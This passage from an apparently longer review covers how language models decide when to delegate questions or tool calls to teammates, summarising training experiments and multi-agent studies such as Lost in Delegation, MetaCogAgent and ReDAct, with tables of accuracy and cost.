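Both columns measure discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. Training on one task didn't improve performance on the other, and training on both worked better than training on either alone. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results, except that it scored 0.66 on comparisons after training on both tasks and 0.69 after training on comparisons alone. Joint training therefore doesn't always produce a signal that both tasks can share.

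The conflict with the Llama-3.1-8B result may come from the difference in tasks. When the teammate's accuracy is fixed, deciding whether to delegate is much like reporting confidence with only two possible values. Both require judging one question, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' comparison requires judging two. The studies also used different models, labels and measures of success, any of which could explain the conflict. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test delegation, and they list abstention and selective answering among the tasks that still need testing.

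Another of their tests separates calibration from discrimination. When they trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw agreement scores, without converting them into rates of correct answers, its AUROC hardly changed but its average calibration error was 0.27 higher. The conversion had taught the model how high its confidence should be, but did little to help it tell right answers from wrong ones. A model could therefore learn where to set its threshold for delegating without getting better at ranking questions by how likely it is to answer them correctly.

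### What the training examples need to vary

A model trained with only one teammate has no reason to learn the role of the teammate's accuracy. Suppose it trains on the ten-question example, always with the 60% teammate. The correct labels are to answer the four easy questions and delegate the other six. If it makes the same choices with new teammates, the team's expected accuracy will be:

| New teammate's accuracy | Choices learned with the 60% teammate | Best choices |
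|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 57% |
| 40% | 60% | 63% |
| 60% | 72% | 72% |
| 80% | 84% | 84% |
| 95% | 93% | 95% |

Testing the model with the 60% or 80% teammate wouldn't reveal the problem. The training set should therefore pair the same question with several teammates, so that the correct choice depends on the teammate's accuracy. A question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly should be labelled "answer" with the 40% teammate and "delegate" with the 60% teammate. A model that has only memorised which questions to delegate will get one of these wrong.

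Training labels should take into account the teammate's accuracy and the cost of delegating, as well as the model's own chance of being right. A researcher can estimate that chance by having the model answer each question several times, then label the question "answer" if the estimate is above the threshold for that teammate and cost, and "delegate" if it is below. Ten answers give only a rough estimate, but most of the resulting mistakes will be near the threshold, where answering and delegating have similar expected results. A simpler method is to label a question "answer" if the model got it right in the baseline test and "delegate" if it got it wrong. However, a model that learns these labels perfectly and always picks the more likely one will answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even if its teammate is right 80% of the time.

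Training should vary the penalties for errors and for delegating independently of the teammate's accuracy, and some changes should call for less delegation. Otherwise the model may learn that any mention of penalties is a reason to delegate. If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for delegating, a model with a 90% accurate teammate should delegate when its confidence in its own answer is below 0.9 − 0.25 = 65%. The threshold is the same with a 65% accurate teammate and no penalty for delegating, so a model that has learned the general rule should make the same choices in both situations. The test should also use accuracies and penalty ratios absent from training.

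A model that fails most of the chemistry questions in its training set and passes most of the history questions can learn to delegate whenever the topic is chemistry. Each topic should therefore include both questions the model can answer and questions it can't, and the test should include entirely new topics. The training set should also cover many topics, because Yax and colleagues' evidence suggests that this would bring more future questions close to something the model has seen, where it can learn to expect its confident errors.

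Variety alone may not be enough, since an earlier attempt to train models on varied confidence targets did little to change their rate of false answers. The model must also still be able to answer questions after training, unlike Yax and colleagues' trained versions, which could only predict the original model's accuracy. If training on delegation changes a model's answers, the researcher has to repeat the baseline test, because labels based on the old answers may no longer describe what the model can do.

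## Delegation in working multi-agent systems

In the games, the experimenter sets the teammate's accuracy and passes each question on word for word. An agent in a working system usually has to estimate how good another agent is at the task, put the request into its own words and use the reply. The system can therefore produce a wrong answer even when delegating was the right choice. Each call also takes time and money.

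Since an agent's accuracy varies by task, some designers replace the single accuracy figure with a more detailed record. In *CADMAS-CTX* (2026), each agent estimates every peer's ability separately for each skill and type of context, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It delegates a subtask only to a peer whose estimate is both high and certain enough. The agents don't share these estimates, so two agents may rate the same peer differently.

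### Searching directly or through another agent

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegating web searches makes answers more accurate. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. Each prompt asked for the publication years of five books, the launch years of four products, the economic growth rates of four countries, or the ages at which Nobel laureates received their prizes. Some facts dated from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, when their training data ends, and others from after.

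Each model worked in four setups. With no tools, it answered from memory. As a single agent, it could also search the web. The other two setups divided the work between an orchestrator without web access and executors with it. The orchestrator split the prompt into separate questions and wrote a request for each. Each executor was another copy of the same model that received only its request and returned only its final answer. The orchestrator had to send out every question under forced delegation, but could answer questions from memory instead under optional delegation.

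The four models, four datasets and two periods make 32 combinations. Optional delegation was less accurate than the single agent in 22 of them, more accurate in 7 and equal in 3. Forced delegation was worse in 21 and better in 10. Many of these differences are small compared with their margins of error, so the averages are more informative:

| Setup | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
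|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

The models knew almost nothing about the later facts without the web, so the orchestrator should have delegated every question about them. With forced delegation, the system still scored 9 points below the single agent. Letting the orchestrator choose lowered the score by only about 2 more points. Most of the loss therefore came from how the agents worked together, and little from bad decisions about when to delegate.

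GPT-5's accuracy dropped the most, from 89% of the 2025 growth rates as a single agent to 43% under optional delegation and 35% under forced delegation. For the same countries in 2019, it got 97% and 98% right with the two kinds of delegation, although it could answer only 38% from memory. So its executors could find and report growth rates, but the process often failed for the 2025 figures.

### What went wrong between the agents

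Orchestrators often added details to a request, and for recent facts these details were often wrong. For example, a user's list included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked its executor for the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The executor replied 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel. When GPT-5 delegated and specified what kind of work a recent title was, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. It also added wrong details when it searched the web itself, but then it could see the results alongside the user's original question.

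Information also got lost when executors reported back to the orchestrator. When a website refused access, a single agent still got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The affected items weren't necessarily the same in each setup, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions. But a single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, whereas an orchestrator learns of it only if the executor mentions it. Stojanovska and colleagues therefore told executors to report pages they couldn't open. On the 2025 growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy by 8 or 9 points and lowered gpt-oss-120b's by about as much.

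Little of the loss comes from orchestrators distrusting the executors. Orchestrators questioned or rejected a correct answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. In one case, gpt-oss-120b received the correct year for a book, 2016, and replaced it with 2022 from memory. Orchestrators more often sent the same question out again after receiving a correct answer, which wasted calls.

The search limits may also have contributed. For four countries, a single agent could make eight searches and open twelve pages, and could devote most of these to the hardest country or use one table for all four. Each executor could make two searches and open three pages. The total allowance was larger under delegation, but an executor that ran out couldn't use another's unused allowance.

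Other studies have found similar losses when agents hand over work. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that makes eight attempts and remembers them all with a chain of eight agents that each make one attempt and pass only a 300-character note to the next. By the end, the chain performed about as well as the single agent had after four attempts, and it had lost between 19% and 48% of the benefit of experience, depending on the model. Giving each new agent the complete record removed the loss, so changing agents did no harm in itself. However, a complete record fills up the new agent's context, and avoiding that is a common reason for delegating.

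An agent can pass on a requirement without conveying that it is mandatory. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied safety conditions that one agent had correctly identified as having to be met before anyone acted. Summaries and plans often turned these conditions into caveats that the next agent could acknowledge and ignore. When the next agent received the original conditions directly, all of them remained binding.

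Agents also fail to pass on information they have. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator delegates programming to a coding agent. In 29 of the 54 cases where the finished program broke the required input and output format, the orchestrator had the missing field name but had not passed it on. The 27 models tested in *PerspectiveGap* (2026) also left out needed information when they wrote prompts for other agents, and they included some information that the recipients had no use for.

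### Delegating by confidence and past results

*MetaCogAgent* reports much better results from a system in which a formula decides when to delegate. Its three agents are all GPT-4 with different instructions. They receive tasks in turn, regardless of content. Before starting, an agent states its confidence, and the system looks up the agent's success rate on that type of task, which it calls a capability profile. It combines the two as

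c = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate

The agent keeps the task if c is at least 0.5. When the two parts differ by more than 0.3, the system raises this threshold by a fifth of the difference.

In one example, the coding agent gets a task that combines programming with probability theory. It states a confidence of 45% and has a success rate of 27% on mathematical tasks, so c is 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.38. The other two agents assess themselves the same way, and the task goes to the reasoning agent, which scores 0.72. If no agent had reached 0.5, all three would have attempted the task and the system would have taken a weighted vote. After each task, the agent's success rate moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the agent was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong.

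The fixed threshold isn't quite the best rule, because an agent that scores 0.55 keeps its task even if a colleague would score 0.9. But it saves the system from consulting every agent about every task.

The system delegated 218 of 700 tasks (31.1%) and got 82.4% of the 700 right. A single GPT-4 got 65.3% right, and a majority vote of the three agents got 77.1%. Delegation rose from 10.5% of easy tasks to 41.5% of hard ones. But the developers built the benchmark themselves, using GPT-4 to write the tasks, and ran the test once. The system also updated its success rates using the benchmark's correct answers, which many working systems couldn't do. Without those updates, it got 79.2% right.

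It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from delegating the right tasks. Agents got 84.1% of the tasks delegated to them right, or about 183 of 218, and about 394 of the 482 tasks they kept. When agents took turns and never delegated, they got 61.8% of all tasks right, or 433. If they had given the same answers to the 482 tasks, they would have got only 39 of the other 218 right, so the system would have delegated mostly tasks its agents would have failed. But the paper also reports 77.3% for a version of the system with delegation switched off. By the same reasoning, the original agents would have got 147 of the 218 right, and delegation would have added only about 5 points to overall accuracy. Both versions without delegation should have worked in nearly the same way, and the paper doesn't explain why their scores differ by 15.5 points.

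The reported number of GPT-4 calls is also puzzling. One self-assessment and one attempt per task would take 1,400 calls, and consulting two colleagues about each delegated task would add 436, for a total of 1,836. The paper reports 1,382.

### Needing a tool and benefiting from it

A threshold on the agent's own confidence tests whether it needs help, but not whether help would improve the answer. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately. They count a model as needing a tool if its unaided answer isn't good enough, and as benefiting from the tool if it scores higher with it than without. They ran each task once without the tool and once with the tool required, then let the model choose whether to use it.

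In one test, seven models wrote descriptions of 500 people, places or other named things from real chat logs, with web search available. The table gives factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 for five of the models. The column for random searching is calculated from the others:

| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Own choice (share searched) | Random searching at the same rate | Best choice in hindsight |
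|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B chose noticeably better than chance. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, whatever the task. GPT-5.5 searched on some tasks and not others, but its choices scored no better than random ones would have. For that model, searching improved some answers and made nearly as many worse, so always searching raised the average score by only 0.01. The hindsight figure of 0.94 is higher than a perfect chooser could achieve, because GPT-5.5's answers varied randomly between runs, and picking the better of two varying results raises the score even if searching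 has no effect.

Searching helped most where the model had done badly alone. It improved 44% of the descriptions on which GPT-OSS-120B had scored low or middling without help, and worsened 32% of those on which it had scored high. How badly a model does alone is therefore a reasonable but incomplete guide to how much a tool will help, because the benefit also depends on how well the model uses the tool. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.02 on a set of arithmetic problems when it used a calculator on 97% of them, and 0.14 when the researchers limited calculator use to 20% of them.

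Wu and colleagues also trained small programs to use a model's internal state to predict need and benefit. The programs predicted need more accurately than most models' own statements did. They were much less accurate at predicting benefit, which makes sense because a model's internal state before a search can't contain what the search will return.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise found that a linear probe could detect from a model's internal state whether it needed a tool. The researchers used the probe to choose a sentence to insert before the model's decision. Saxena and Upadhyay's experiment was similar, but their inserted sentence carried no information about the task. The probe-based method reduced tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy, while the best prompting-based alternative reduced them by only 4.2% at comparable accuracy.

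Models also handle limits on time and money poorly. Wu and colleagues found that they often exceeded their budgets or used calls where the benefit was small. In one test by You and colleagues, which described the expert's delay as the state of a server, Phi-4-mini asked for help on 68.6% of questions when there was no delay and 29.7% when the delay was 20 seconds, but 70.8% when it was 150 seconds.

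### Small models that defer to larger ones

Delegation has a clearer purpose when the other model is more capable but more expensive. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested this on household tasks in a text-based simulation, where an agent might have to find an object, clean it and put it away. A small model proposes each step. If the average probability of the tokens in its proposal is too low, a large model chooses the step instead. The researchers set the threshold so that the large model would take about five steps per task, and it ended up taking about 15% of all steps. These are the results for one pair of models:

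| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, deferring at random | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Qwen3-80B, deferring when uncertain | 79.0% | $15.39 |
| Qwen3-480B alone | 79.3% | $52.44 |

The pair matched the large model at less than a third of the cost. Random deferral produced about 8 of the 11 points gained, so most of the improvement came simply from involving a better model. The remaining 3 points are within the margin of error for this pair, but deferring when uncertain also beat random deferral in the other pairings. The uncertainty signal was only moderately informative. In a separate check, it separated good steps from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.68, which is within the range Ackerman found for token probabilities.

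With a better confidence signal, a team can be more accurate than either of its members. *System Switch* (2026) pairs a fast model with a slower one that reasons before deciding. On 600 questions, one fast model got 59% right and the slow model 69%. The pair got 82% right when the fast model deferred the half of its decisions in which it was least confident, using a confidence measure with an AUROC of 0.87. Another fast model got 86% right alone, and deferring to the same slow model never improved on that, although deferring by confidence did less harm than deferring at random. These results were calculated afterwards from stored answers. In live use, the fast model has to decide every half second, which would leave the slow model too little time to reason about even 30% of the decisions.

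### Why the results differ and what to measure

Stojanovska and colleagues compared delegation with a single agent that had the same abilities and search tool, so an executor could add little beyond a fresh context. In *ReDAct*, the large model was much better than the small one. The agents in *MetaCogAgent* received tasks without regard to their specialities, so delegation could correct many mismatches.

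The systems also differ in what the teammate receives. Stojanovska and colleagues' executors received only a rewritten request, while *MetaCogAgent* passes on the task itself and *ReDAct* gives the large model the full history of earlier steps. *MetaCogAgent* and *ReDAct*, the two successful systems, also use a fixed rule to decide when to delegate. When delegation was optional, Stojanovska and colleagues' orchestrator had to decide for itself. It was told to delegate whatever it didn't know, but it wasn't told how accurate the executor was. Leaving the decision to the orchestrator can't be the main reason for the poor results, because forced delegation removed that decision and did only slightly better.

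Sending executors the user's own wording would help show which difference matters most. If accuracy on the delegated items rose to the single agent's level, the rewriting would be the cause. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be the search limits or what the executors left out of their replies.

To show whether an agent delegates the right items, a system's developers would also need a baseline test of the agent and the teammate's accuracy on the delegated items. *Lost in Delegation* already contains most of this data. Its no-tools setup serves as the baseline test, and its forced-delegation setup measures how well the executors do on every item, including any losses in the handover. When orchestrators had the choice, they answered 21% of items from memory. Comparing results on those items across the other two setups would show how many the model knew and how many an executor would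 have got right. *MetaCogAgent* does not report how many of its 218 delegated tasks the original agents would have got right.

A teammate's accuracy on other tasks doesn't reliably show how accurate it will be on delegated work. *DecisionBench* (2026) gives agents short profiles of ten other models and tells them to delegate only if the gain is worth the cost. In one version, the profiles include pass rates for particular skills. But the chosen model sees only the delegating agent's description of the subtask. If that description leaves out something important, the model will be less accurate on the subtask than its profile suggests.
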